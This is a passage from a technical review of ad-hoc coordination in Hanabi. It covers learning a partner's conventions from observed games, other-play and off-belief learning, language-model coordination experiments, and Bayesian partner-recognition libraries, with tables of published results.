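The last column is for a newcomer that tries a different code in each game until one works. The probability that it has found the right code by game t is t/120. After ten warm-up games, the scored game is the eleventh, so its chance there is 11/120, or about 9%.

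Hanabi lies somewhere between the two assumptions. When a partner misreads a hint and plays the wrong card, the newcomer learns which card this partner associates with the hint, not just that its own code was wrong. But it learns nothing about hints that neither player gave before the team lost its third life. The table also overstates the benefit of watching, because the record of one real game doesn't reveal a whole code.

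In the middle column, the average over ten blind games is 0.90, although the first game almost always fails. Someone who saw only that average could conclude that the agent coordinates well with strangers. Reporting each game's score separately would prevent this mistake and show how quickly the agent improves.

Coordination is harder when the partner also adapts. In the example with two conventions, if both players respond to a failed game by switching to the convention the other just used, they will fail every game after that too. If each player instead switches with probability ½ after a failure, exactly one of them switches half the time, and the next game succeeds. Their expected average over ten blind games is then about 0.90, compared with 0.95 when the partner doesn't adapt.

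In the toy model, a newcomer that has watched beforehand already uses the partner's convention in the first game, so the partner has no reason to change. Real partners may still adapt to other differences in the newcomer's play, and records of the team playing without the newcomer won't show how.

### How much evidence is in ten games?

Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player games from hanab.live. These games ranged from 52 to 76 turns and averaged 65.45, so ten of them contain about 650 actions. Their three-player games averaged 57.86 turns, so ten of those contain about 580 actions, split among more players.

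The rules allow a rough estimate of how many of the 650 actions are hints, plays and discards. After the deal, a two-player game has 40 cards left in the deck, and players draw one each time they play or discard. If the deck runs out, a game therefore has about 41 plays and discards, and about 24 hints. The released games have an average score of 23.37, so a team makes at least 23 plays a game on average. Ten games therefore contain roughly 240 hints, 235 plays and 175 discards. The counts will differ a little for games in which the team completes every stack early.

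These actions aren't equally informative about conventions. In the human games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, 65% of plays used cards that one hint had pointed to, and the convention gap for these plays was about 36 percentage points. Another 5% used cards that no hint had pointed to, with a gap of about 46 points. Since the overall gap was 26.2 points, the gap for the remaining 30% must have been close to zero. Two or more hints had pointed to those cards, so the player usually knew enough to play them without relying on a convention.

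If the same proportions hold in the released games, about 165 of the 235 plays involve cards touched by at most one hint, and these plays account for nearly all of the measured gap. The other 70 mostly show the team playing cards it has good literal reasons to play, which a newcomer would expect from any competent team. They can still help indirectly. For example, giving a card a second hint suggests that the first wasn't enough for this partner.

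Ten games also don't cover every situation. Sarmasi notes that some of the Hanabi programs in the study rarely or never give hints, and others are too weak to reach the late game. If the newcomer plays well enough to get further than a weak team usually does, it may have to rely on general knowledge from that point.

Strong teams pose a different problem because they make few mistakes. The lowest score in the released two-player games is 13, and half of the games score 24 or more. An agent that watches ten of these games will see plenty of successful coordination but very little of what the team does after a misunderstanding. A newcomer probably needs that information most, since it's the player most likely to cause a misunderstanding.

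### Who has run the test?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published result that follows the ten-game protocol in full. Bard and colleagues didn't run it. Their agents made no use of sample games, so the scores of about 1 point for mixed pairs measure how well two unfamiliar conventions happen to fit together, not how well an agent learns from observation. The scores are still a useful floor for later agents.

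Canaan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no agent took advantage of the observed games, and in 2020 they still knew of no published agent that did. Their own adaptive agent estimated its partner's type during play. *Learning to Cooperate with Unknown Agents in the Hanabi Challenge*, a University of Virginia thesis, describes most earlier work as focused on self-play, with little attention to unfamiliar teams.

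The closest attempt is Sarmasi's, which uses eight Hanabi programs, including simple rule-based players and one agent trained with Rainbow. The programs came from different codebases and couldn't play together directly, so Sarmasi recorded 500,000 games from each one and trained a neural network to copy it. The copies chose the same action as the originals between 66.7% and 99.7% of the time.

Sarmasi then held out one agent at a time and trained the network on the games of the other seven. The training method, model-agnostic meta-learning, looks for starting weights that the network can quickly adjust to a new agent. The network then received ten games from the held-out agent, adjusted its weights to imitate that agent's actions, and played 50 games with it. Sarmasi ran this evaluation ten times for each partner, for a total of 500 games per partner.

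The adjusted network did better than a network trained on the ten games alone, and better than a partner picked at random from the collection, so knowledge of other teams helped. But once the network had trained enough on the other seven agents, it played better without first being adjusted to the ten observed games.

The network may not have needed the ten games, because most of the held-out agents in Sarmasi's pool share code with agents it had trained on. Simplebot, Valuebot and Holmesbot come from one codebase, and four other programs come from another. Copies of the first three averaged between 11.2 and 18.3 points when paired with each other. When Valuebot is held out, the network has already trained on its two closest relatives, and it may need no records to play well with Valuebot. We therefore can't conclude from this result that ten games contain too little information.

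The method may also be at fault. Sarmasi mentions earlier findings, from outside Hanabi, that the adjustment step in this kind of meta-learning adds little. The network also treats the ten games as examples to copy, rather than working out a convention and planning around it. Sarmasi divides the task into modelling the partner and using the model to choose good actions, and attempts only the first. An imitator can be a decent teammate if the partner plays well with a copy of itself, but it will also copy the partner's weaknesses.

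Sarmasi also departed from the original protocol by testing only two-player games, with 500 games per partner instead of 1,000 and ten repetitions instead of 100 different sets. Playing 50 games in a row doesn't break the rule about resetting, because the network has no memory of earlier turns or games.

A more serious departure is that the partners were imperfect copies. The copies of two rule-based programs, Outer and Iggi, averaged under 2 points together, whereas Jeon and Kim found that such programs usually do about as well together as the weaker one does alone. Copying errors may have caused misunderstandings that the originals wouldn't have had, though the two studies may also have scored lost games differently.

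Still, Sarmasi tested the same network with and without the ten games, a comparison the original recommendations lack. Without that comparison, the better-than-baseline scores would have looked like evidence that the agent had learned from watching.

Most other researchers who study adaptation have the agent learn by playing with its partner. The 2019 Hanabi competition had a learning track in which agents met the same partners repeatedly, and *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) includes a version in which the agent carries over what it learned from a fixed number of games with its partner. Nekoei and colleagues observed in 2023 that the details of the original challenge had remained open while researchers turned to zero-shot coordination. In their benchmark, the agent again faces unfamiliar partners, but it plays with them instead of watching them.

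Dizdarević and colleagues come closer to learning by observation, since their agents learn from recorded games and the test partners don't learn. But developers can train on all 1,858 two-player games, about 186 times the ten-game allowance. The games also come from a whole community, whose members combine a shared set of conventions in different ways. An agent that learns from them prepares for a population of players and doesn't have to work out one team's habits.

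Language models could in principle take the test without retraining, because a developer can put the ten records in the prompt. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) evaluates 17 language models in Hanabi games with two to five players and releases more than 1,520 recorded games. These recordings are meant for further training, though, not for showing a model how a new partner plays before their first game.

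## How well can an agent do with no information about its partner?

Watching a partner's games is only useful if the agent then plays better than it could have without watching. In Hanabi, that baseline can be high when both players learned by the same method. Agents trained with other-play or off-belief learning, which both discourage private codes, average more than 20 points with such partners, even if they have never played with them or watched them. Their scores can drop sharply when the partner learned by a different method.

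### Other-play

In ordinary self-play training, two players can settle on a convention such as "red means your first card" because each always meets the same partner. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed for zero-shot coordination, renames the interchangeable parts of the game, which in Hanabi are the colours. Each player gets its own random renaming in every training game, so a card that looks red to one player may look blue to the other, and a hint of "red" may arrive as "blue". The renaming leaves the rules unchanged, but a convention tied to particular colours usually fails.

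A symmetry φ is a renaming of the game's states, observations and actions that changes neither its rules nor its rewards. Self-play training looks for a team policy A that maximises J(A₁, A₂), the team's average score. Other-play instead maximises:

J<sub>OP</sub>(A) = average over all φ of J(A₁, φ(A₂))

Here φ(A₂) is the second player's policy after the renaming. Applying the same further renaming ψ to both players doesn't change the score, so J(A₁, φ(A₂)) equals J(ψ(A₁), ψ(φ(A₂))). Averaging over ψ as well gives each player an independent random renaming. J<sub>OP</sub> is therefore the average score of two players who learned the same strategy but chose their labels separately. By this measure, all 120 codes in the toy colour game score no better than guessing.

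Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the strangers can only choose at random and expect 0.1 points. Now suppose that one lever pays only 0.9. There are two sensible plans:

- Pull one of the nine levers that still pay 1. A stranger with the same plan picks the same lever with probability 1/9, so the expected score is about 0.11.
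- Pull the lever that pays 0.9. No renaming can swap it with another lever, so a stranger with the same plan always picks it too, and the score is 0.9.

Agents trained by self-play choose a 1-point lever over the 0.9-point lever because it is worth more. In experiments with 30 training runs, self-play agents earned 1 point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-play agents earned 0.9 points with both groups.

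The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. An other-play agent paired with a self-play agent would score zero every time, since the self-play agent never pulls that lever. A newcomer that had watched the self-play agent for one round could copy its choice and score 1.

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method. They tested two additions to it, separately and together: other-play, and an extra task in which the network predicts whether a card is playable or safe to discard. They trained 12 agents with each version, three for each of four network designs, and had each pair play 10,000 games.

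| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved cross-play with almost no loss in self-play. But the extra task alone improved cross-play slightly more, apparently because it encouraged agents to act on what hints literally reveal. Other-play therefore accounts for only part of the 22.07.

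Renaming colours also can't remove a convention that treats every colour alike. One agent trained with other-play used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The agent that cooperated best in the same group mostly used colour hints to protect a card, or to clarify it in combination with a later rank hint. Both conventions survive any renaming, but they are incompatible with each other.

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) identified the general problem, which is that several incompatible policies can tie for the highest J<sub>OP</sub> and other-play has no consistent way to choose between them. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result is optimal when players share a learning algorithm but no labels. They weren't satisfied, though, because zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid arbitrary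 tie-breaking.

### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, took a different approach. Their method changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions, and it doesn't need a list of symmetries. It starts with a fixed policy π₀, which usually chooses actions at random, and trains a new policy π₁ in three steps:

1. At each turn, the agent considers which cards could be hidden. It weighs the possibilities as if π₀ had chosen every past action.
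2. It estimates the future score of each available action, assuming that everyone follows π₁ from then on.
3. It adjusts π₁ to favour the actions with the highest estimates, then repeats the process.

Let h be everything the agent has seen and done, and let B₀(h) be its belief about the hidden cards under π₀. The value of action a, and the probability of choosing it, are:

Q(a | h) = expected future score if the hidden cards follow B₀(h), the agent takes a, and everyone then follows π₁

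π₁(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(a | h) / T)

The number T controls how strongly the agent prefers the action with the highest Q. When T is close to zero, the agent almost always chooses that action.

A random player's choice of hint doesn't depend on what the receiver needs to know. In the earlier example of "play" and "keep" teams, a level 1 agent would therefore still put the chance that the card is playable at 50% after the hint. The agent can still use the hint's literal content, because a card identified as red is red whoever gave the hint. It also learns to give useful hints, since it expects its partner to act sensibly on literal information.

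In the lamp game with the cat and the dog, off-belief learning makes Bob treat the lamp as a random signal, so he would rather quit for 0.5 than guess. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the lamp, 1 from quitting herself, or 5 from showing Bob the animal, so she shows him. Off-belief learning found this solution in all ten independent training runs, and the agents scored 5 both with themselves and with one another. Self-play agents split about evenly between the two lamp conventions.

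The method assumes that past moves were random but future moves will be competent, and this difference matters. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to give the best response to a partner that always acts at random. These agents quit for 1 point, since spending points to show Bob the animal gains nothing if he will guess at random.

Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning leads to a single policy for a given π₀ and positive T. Because π₀ fixes the beliefs in advance, the values of the actions at the last turn are also fixed, and the formula turns them into one set of probabilities. Those probabilities determine the values at the turn before, and so on back to the start. In self-play training, beliefs depend on the policy the agents are still learning, and many combinations of beliefs and policy can be consistent.

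The proof requires players to take turns. If two players had to choose matching options at the same time, neither would have a past action to interpret, and training could settle on either option.

Hanabi is too large for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the hidden hand from what a player has seen. During training, the agent samples a possible hand from this network and simulates what would happen next. Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *Off-Team Learning* that the network suffers from covariate shift, meaning it has to make predictions in situations unlike those it learned from. For example, a network trained on a random player's games rarely sees the positions that a competent π₁ often reaches.

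### From literal hints to predictable conventions

An agent that uses only the literal meaning of hints misses a lot of information. Off-belief learning recovers some of it in levels. The first level uses random play as π₀, the second uses the first level's policy, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level 1 agent hints at a card twice as often when it is playable as when it isn't. A level 2 agent that gave a card a 50% chance of being playable would raise its estimate to 67% after the hint.

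Hu and colleagues trained five agents at each level and evaluated each model on 5,000 two-player games. They also tested the agents with two unfamiliar partners, Rank Bot and Color Bot, which mainly use ranks or colours to tell a partner what to play. The SAD results come from the 12 older agents, which had different network designs.

| Agent | With itself | With agents from other runs | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
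|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Level 1's self-play score of 20.92 shows how far a Hanabi team can get with almost no conventions. Its score falls by only 0.07 points when it plays with a partner from another run. It can already identify both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. For about another 28%, it can identify only the rank, but when Hu and colleagues inspected these plays, they found that the cards were safe whatever their colour.

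Level 1 agents have a small convention gap, and it hardly changes when they play with partners from other runs. Fukushima and Puphal report a gap of 1.2 percentage points with those partners. The little information these agents take from each other's choices therefore doesn't depend much on having trained together.

Higher levels use conventions, but independent runs arrive at nearly the same ones because they all build on the same starting policy. At level 4, agents from different runs average 23.76 when paired, about a third of a point below the self-play score. An agent would therefore gain very little by watching such a partner first. The advantage over other-play is larger with three players, where level 4 scores 23.02 in cross-play and other-play scores 17.36.

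### When the partner learned differently

Other-play and off-belief learning both assume that the partner's designer chose the same method. Other-play also requires knowledge of the game's symmetries, and off-belief learning requires everyone to start from the same π₀, or from one that leads to the same beliefs. Even so, two teams could follow the same published method and write quite different code.

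Wolski and colleagues tested whether such differences matter for other-play in Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 versions of the training code, varying details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They dropped 11 versions whose agents scored below 5 in self-play. Among the remaining 11, pairs of agents from the same version averaged 4.89, and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85. Other-play therefore seems robust to ordinary coding choices, at least in this game and among versions that learn to play competently. Agents could still differ more if separate teams wrote their own code.

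A different training method matters much more. In *Any-Play* (2022), Keane Lucas and Ross Allen paired agents from different zero-shot methods and found that scores fell. They called this inter-algorithm cross-play and designed a method, also named Any-Play, to handle it better. Wolski and colleagues leave such pairings out of their test because designers in zero-shot coordination can agree on a method beforehand.

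Other-play agents average 21.77 in Hanabi with one another but only 4.05 with Color Bot. Color Bot was also trained with other-play, but with an extra reward for colour hints early in training. Without that reward, other-play consistently settles on rank hints. Much of its high cross-play score seems to depend on separate runs having the same preference, and a small change in training can break that agreement.

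Off-belief learning does better with Color Bot, and its score rises with each level. With Rank Bot, its score peaks at 15.99 at level 2 but falls to 14.46 by level 4. The higher levels' conventions fit a partner that uses colours but not one that relies on ranks.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to meet Rank Bot or Color Bot. It averages (14.46 + 21.78) / 2 = 18.1 points if it always uses the level 4 policy, and 13.4 if it always uses other-play. If it could recognise its partner and choose the better policy each time, it would average (22.81 + 21.78) / 2 = 22.3, about 4.2 points more than the best fixed choice. The 22.81 is somewhat inflated because Rank Bot is one of the five other-play agents, but a gain of several points is plausible. Ten observed games would help far more here than with a partner from off-belief learning.

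### Can these agents still play with people?

These agents may also work with people, even though people don't learn Hanabi by either method. A person may use hints in similar ways for other reasons, and an agent that avoids obscure codes should be easier for anyone to understand.

Hu and colleagues tested their other-play agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with the other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without being told how either worked. Two people played each deck, one with each agent.

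The people averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, but kept the points they had already earned. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The result supports the claim that other-play can help with human partners, though a team that loses all its lives in nearly half its games is still unreliable.

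The self-play agent in this test did badly with people, even though it had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Researchers often use such cross-play between runs as an easier substitute for human tests, and this example suggests that they should be careful. Off-belief learning has some support, since its level 4 agents averaged 16.76 with a bot that imitates human players, compared with 8.55 for other-play.

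People also sometimes coordinate through resemblances that off-belief learning ignores. In the hint-guess game, one player knows which card in their partner's hand is the target and shows the partner a card from their own hand. People tend to show a card that shares a feature with the target. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) reports that off-belief learning does poorly in this game because it is designed to prevent cheap talk, meaning messages that can be sent without penalty. A guesser who treats the shown card as a random choice learns nothing from it about the target.

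### Language models in small coordination games

Language models learn from human text, so they might share some of the expectations that help people coordinate. In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues found that they do in hint-guess, where four models nearly always gave the hint a person would give and their partners usually understood it. But the models were much less reliable in most of the nine other games in the study.

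Hayler and colleagues used models in two ways. A text agent reads a description of the game and chooses each action as it plays, while a code agent writes a program for both players in advance. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that they would have to work with independently developed partners. For the lamp game, five models wrote six programs each.

| Model | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With other models' programs |
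|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

Most programs used the lamp instead of taking the guaranteed 5 points. They often put the animals and the lamp's settings in order and matched them up, but the order differed between programs. A lit lamp means "cat" if "on" comes before "off", but "dog" if off and on stand for 0 and 1. Even programs written by the same model could differ, although the middle column is based on only three pairings per model.

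More capable models didn't consistently do better as text agents. Claude Opus 5 showed the animal 0% of the time at low reasoning effort and 74% at high effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol went only from 6% to 11%. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, usually found the safe solution. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, the share of cases in which it showed the animal fell from about 75% to about 5%. Instead, it turned on the lamp regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing about the animal.

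A short shared instruction solved this particular problem. Text agents told to avoid any signalling convention that an equally good one could replace consistently showed the animal and scored 5. The same instruction lowered scores in a ten-round game in which players could develop a convention during play. Teams of Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 95.8 points to 50, and teams of GPT-5.2 from 82.7 to 50, because they kept choosing the safe action. Off-belief learning has a related weakness, since it continues to interpret a partner's earlier actions as if π₀ had chosen them.

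### Language models in Hanabi

Hayler and colleagues also tried a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost everything because they interpreted a repeated hint differently. The yellow 1 was already on its stack, and GPT-5.2 held another, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1. GPT-5.2 had also just drawn a playable red 1. Gemini then hinted rank 1 again, which applied to both cards.

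Gemini reasoned that GPT-5.2 already knew about the older 1, so the hint would draw attention to the new card. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner wouldn't hint at a useless card, and concluded that both 1s must be playable. It played the older one, a useless yellow 1, and the team scored zero. Both interpretations are reasonable, but GPT-5.2 might have avoided the mistake if it had watched an earlier game in which Gemini repeated a hint to point out a new card.

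The 17 models in the January 2026 study *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* played full Hanabi, with ten games for each team size. Every member of a team was normally a copy of the same model. The study compared three prompts:

- Watson describes the current position and what players know directly from hints.
- Sherlock adds a computer-generated list of what each card could be, along with general strategy advice and instructions to estimate probabilities.
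- Mycroft leaves the model to work out those possibilities itself and carry its notes from one turn to the next.

With Watson and Sherlock, reasoning models generally scored above 13 and other models below 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18. o3 scored about 1.2 points lower with Mycroft than with Sherlock, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower. Teams kept their points even if they lost their last life. Despite this more generous scoring, they did worse than level 1 of off-belief learning, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

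The study also mixed two models using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini gave a score between the two, and adding it to a five-player team helped even though it took only a fifth of the turns. By contrast, self-play agents' scores collapse when they change partners. The language models may cooperate more easily because, like the simple rule-based programs, they depend less on private codes. But two models are too few to show that this holds for language models in general.

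Neither study tested whether a model could learn from its partner's earlier games. Hayler and colleagues added examples of successful coordination to some prompts for the lamp game, but they wrote the examples themselves and based them on three other games. Across all 16 pairings of four models, the average score was 3.3 without examples, 4.3 with them and 5.0 with the shared instruction. Each pairing played only five games, so the one-point improvement with the examples could easily be due to chance. The examples showed general principles of coordination and contained no information about how the particular partner used the lamp.

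## Can an agent recognise its partner among strategies it already knows?

An agent that already knows several ways a team might play has much less to learn from a partner's games, because it only has to decide which of them fits what it sees. For example, an agent with good responses to both Rank Bot and Color Bot needs just enough evidence to tell the two apart, and telling them apart is worth about four points a game.

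### How the library method works

The usual approach has four steps:

1. Before the agent meets anyone, its designer collects a library of candidate strategies and prepares a best response to each.
2. Whenever the new partner acts, the agent computes how probable that action was under each candidate.
3. It multiplies each candidate's weight by that probability, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, as in the example of the "play" and "keep" teams.
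4. It plays the best response to the candidate with the most weight, or the action that does best on average over all the weighted candidates.

Suppose the library holds three candidates that differ only in how often they play their newest card after a colour hint, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05. The agent starts with equal weights on all three and sees its partner respond to three colour hints.

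| Partner's response | Weight of 0.8 candidate | Weight of 0.3 candidate | Weight of 0.05 candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Plays newest card | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Plays newest card | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Doesn't play it | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The last row comes from the products 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 and 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002, each divided by their sum.

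The two options in step 4 can lead to different moves. Suppose a hint is worth giving only if the partner will play the newest card more than two-thirds of the time. The most likely candidate would play it 80% of the time, so an agent that considers only that candidate gives the hint. The average over all three candidates is about 63%, so an agent that uses the whole mixture does not. Only the mixture accounts for the one in three chance that the most likely candidate is wrong.

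Step 2 is hard because the partner chooses its hints by looking at the agent's hand, which the agent can't see. The agent has to work out what each candidate strategy would have done for every hand the agent might hold, then average over those hands. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, puts the number of possibilities at around 100,000 for four unknown cards at the start of a game. The averaging is unnecessary if the record of the game shows every card.

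### A partner that isn't in the library

Bayes' rule divides all the weight among the candidates in the library, so even if the partner isn't one of them, some candidate usually ends up with nearly all of it.

Suppose the real partner plays the newest card half the time. One play and one refusal have probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the 0.3 candidate and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the 0.8 candidate, so each such pair multiplies the odds for the 0.3 candidate by about 1.31. After 20 hints, half of them followed by a play, the 0.3 candidate has 94% of the weight. After 40 it has 99.6%, and after 100 the odds are about 800,000 to 1. Real partners won't split their responses so evenly, and in about one run in ten the 0.8 candidate would still be ahead after 100 hints. Ten two-player games contain roughly 240 hints, so an agent that watches them could easily become almost certain of a candidate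 that is wrong.

The mistake loses points. Suppose another hint is worth giving whenever the chance of a play is above 40%. The real chance is 50%, but the agent is sure it is 30% and never gives the hint. Watching more games only makes the agent more confident in its wrong estimate.

The weights only compare the candidates with each other, so the agent can check separately whether the best one fits well. In 100 hints, the 0.3 candidate would play the newest card about 30 times, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Fifty plays is more than four standard deviations above that, so the agent should doubt that any strategy in the library matches its partner, even if the weights strongly favour one.

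An "unknown" option builds this check into the calculation. In the example, it could stand for a partner whose probability of playing might be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at first. A particular record with k plays in n hints then has the following probability:

P(record | unknown) = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n hints led to a play. If all four options start with equal weights, "unknown" has 59% of the weight after 10 plays in 20 hints, 86% after 20 in 40, and 99.9% after 50 in 100. Including "unknown" does little harm when the library contains the partner's strategy. If the partner plays after 6 of 20 hints, the 0.3 candidate has 80% of the weight and "unknown" has 20%.

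This works for one habit, but a Hanabi strategy has many. The simplest substitute, an "unknown" partner that acts at random, would rarely be the best match, because a competent stranger resembles almost any competent program more than it resembles random play. Canaan and colleagues found that rule-based agents from separate runs, which behaved in broadly similar ways, chose the same action in 62% of situations, with an average of 13 legal actions available. A more useful "unknown" option has to apply what the agent learns in one situation to others, for instance through a learned encoding of the partner.

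The agent could also allow for a partner that blends strategies. A partner that acts like the 0.8 candidate 40% of the time and like the 0.3 candidate 60% of the time plays the newest card half the time. The weights in Bayes' rule can't represent such a partner, because each weight is the probability that a single candidate is right. But if one candidate takes yellow to mean card 2 and another takes it to mean card 4, a blended response halfway between the two suits neither.

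A safe default is a general strategy that does reasonably well with most partners. The agent should switch to a specialised response only when a candidate has a large weight and also predicts the partner's actions well. A large weight alone isn't enough, since the wrong candidate in the example reaches 94% after only 20 hints.

### Goodman's competition winner

Goodman's agent won the Hanabi competition at a 2018 games conference. In the mixed track, each agent played with unfamiliar programs and had 40 milliseconds per move. Goodman's agent chose its moves by simulating how the game might continue.

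Ordinary search of this kind fails in Hanabi, because the simulated partner acts on information that the real partner doesn't have. If the partner holds a playable red 2, the simulated partner plays it with or without a hint, so hints look worthless. Goodman solved this by redrawing a simulated player's hand at the start of each of that player's turns, using only cards consistent with the hints the player had received.

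For the mixed track, Goodman added a Bayesian model of the partner. According to Canaan and colleagues, neural networks imitated a pool of sample agents, and Goodman's program tracked which one best matched its current partner. The program drew all its evidence from the game in progress, so it needed no earlier games.

The winner averaged 13.28 points in the mixed track and 20.57 with copies of itself. The runner-up, entered by Canaan and colleagues, followed fixed lists of rules and averaged 12.85 and 17.52. The winner therefore led by about 3 points among copies but only about 0.4 with strangers. The two programs also searched differently, so the scores don't isolate the value of recognising a partner. Still, the competition's partners can't have demanded much adaptation if fixed rules did almost as well with them.

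### A pool built for variety

In 2019, Canaan and colleagues pointed out that an agent can do well with a fixed pool of partners by storing a response to each one. They preferred a program that could generate a new pool for every test. In their 2020 version, each agent is an ordered list of 15 rules drawn from a set of 135. The program sorts agents into 400 cells by how often they hint and how much they know about the cards they play, and keeps the best agent it finds in each cell. Each of three runs tried a million agents and filled 310 or 311 cells.

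Two agents from the same cell in different runs usually had fewer than one rule in common at the same position. Yet such pairs averaged 10.02 points, compared with 10.04 when agents played with their own copies. A partner's cell therefore seems a reasonable guide to how to play with it. For each cell, Canaan and colleagues looked up which agent in the pool had scored best with the agent in that cell. They also chose a generalist, the agent with the highest average score across the pool.

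An agent that knew its partner's cell averaged 12.99 with the pool it had prepared for, compared with 12.25 for the generalist and 10.37 for an agent that had to estimate the cell during play. The estimating agent remembered its partner between games and played up to 1,000 games with each one, but its estimates were still off by an average of 0.11 for hint frequency and 0.27 for card knowledge, when a cell is only 0.05 wide. It tended to underestimate both. More games of the same sort wouldn't have helped, because the partner apparently behaved differently with a newcomer than with a copy of itself.

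Watching games before playing might solve this problem. The table of responses classifies partners by how they play with their own copies, which is what observed games show. Ten games contain several hundred decisions, enough to estimate hint frequency to within about 0.02. A watcher could plausibly find the right cell, or one next to it, and gain up to 0.7 points over the generalist, whereas the agent that estimated the cell during play scored 1.9 points below the generalist.

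As a safe default, the agent could also follow the generalist until it had played a set number of turns with its partner, then switch. Changing that number made little difference to how well it played after switching, and a turn count doesn't measure how good the agent's estimate of its partner is.

### Seven candidates and one game

*On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, by Jaleh Zand, Jack Parker-Holder and Stephen Roberts, applies the library method to seven two-player Hanabi strategies. Four are rule-based bots from Sarmasi's collection (Valuebot, Holmesbot, Iggi and Piers), and one is a Rainbow agent. The other two, MAPPO-1 and MAPPO-2, learned by the same self-play method with different random seeds.

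The agent cannot see its own hand, so it uses Gibbs sampling to guess its hand and its partner's strategy in turn. After each of its partner's actions, it samples a hand that would explain the action if its current guess about the partner is right. It then samples a candidate strategy that would explain the action if it held that hand. Each sampled strategy gets one vote, and the agent plays the strategy with the most votes. It also removes any candidate that gave the observed action almost no chance.

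All the evidence comes from a single game, in which the partner takes perhaps 30 turns. When the partner's strategy was in the library, the agent averaged 13.8 to 23.0 points, depending on the partner. Picking a candidate at random gave 5.1 to 10.2 points.

The agent's first guess about its partner hardly affected its score. Holmesbot and Rainbow score less than 1 point together, but an agent that started as Holmesbot still averaged 19.5 with Rainbow, compared with 20.2 for the best starting guess. The agent must usually have dropped the wrong guess before losing three lives.

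Deleting candidates probably helps it recognise partners this quickly. A rule-based program tends to choose the same action in the same situation, so one unexpected action can eliminate it as a candidate. The same rule could be risky with human partners, since a single slip might remove the right candidate for the rest of the game.

Zand and colleagues then removed each partner's own strategy from the library and let the agent play earlier games with the same partner. The agent repeated the identification in these games until one ended with a score above zero, then kept its final candidate from that game.

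| Partner | Partner in library | Partner left out, first game | Left out, after four games | Best remaining candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-1 | 22.96 | 10.44 | 14.52 | 16.41 |
| MAPPO-2 | 21.74 | 11.90 | 14.86 | 15.66 |
| Holmesbot | 13.79 | 13.31 | 17.33 | 17.49 |
| Iggi | 16.09 | 10.03 | 11.05 | 13.24 |
| Piers | 16.35 | 9.92 | 11.43 | 12.75 |
| Rainbow | 19.98 | 11.36 | 14.21 | 16.30 |
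| Valuebot | 16.10 | 14.28 | 17.24 | 17.44 |

With the partner left out of the library, the average over all seven was 11.6 in the first game, 13.5 after one earlier game and 14.4 after four. An agent that always chose the best remaining candidate from the start would average 15.6. Identifying the partner during the first game therefore lowers the average score by about 4 points, and watching beforehand could in principle recover most of them. The agent would need a better library to average more than 15.6.

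Holmesbot's row shows a different problem. After four games, the agent did better when Holmesbot was not in its library. Zand and colleagues assumed that the best response to any strategy is a copy of it. But Valuebot scores 17.49 with Holmesbot, while two copies of Holmesbot score only 15.76, so identifying the partner correctly led the agent to a worse response.

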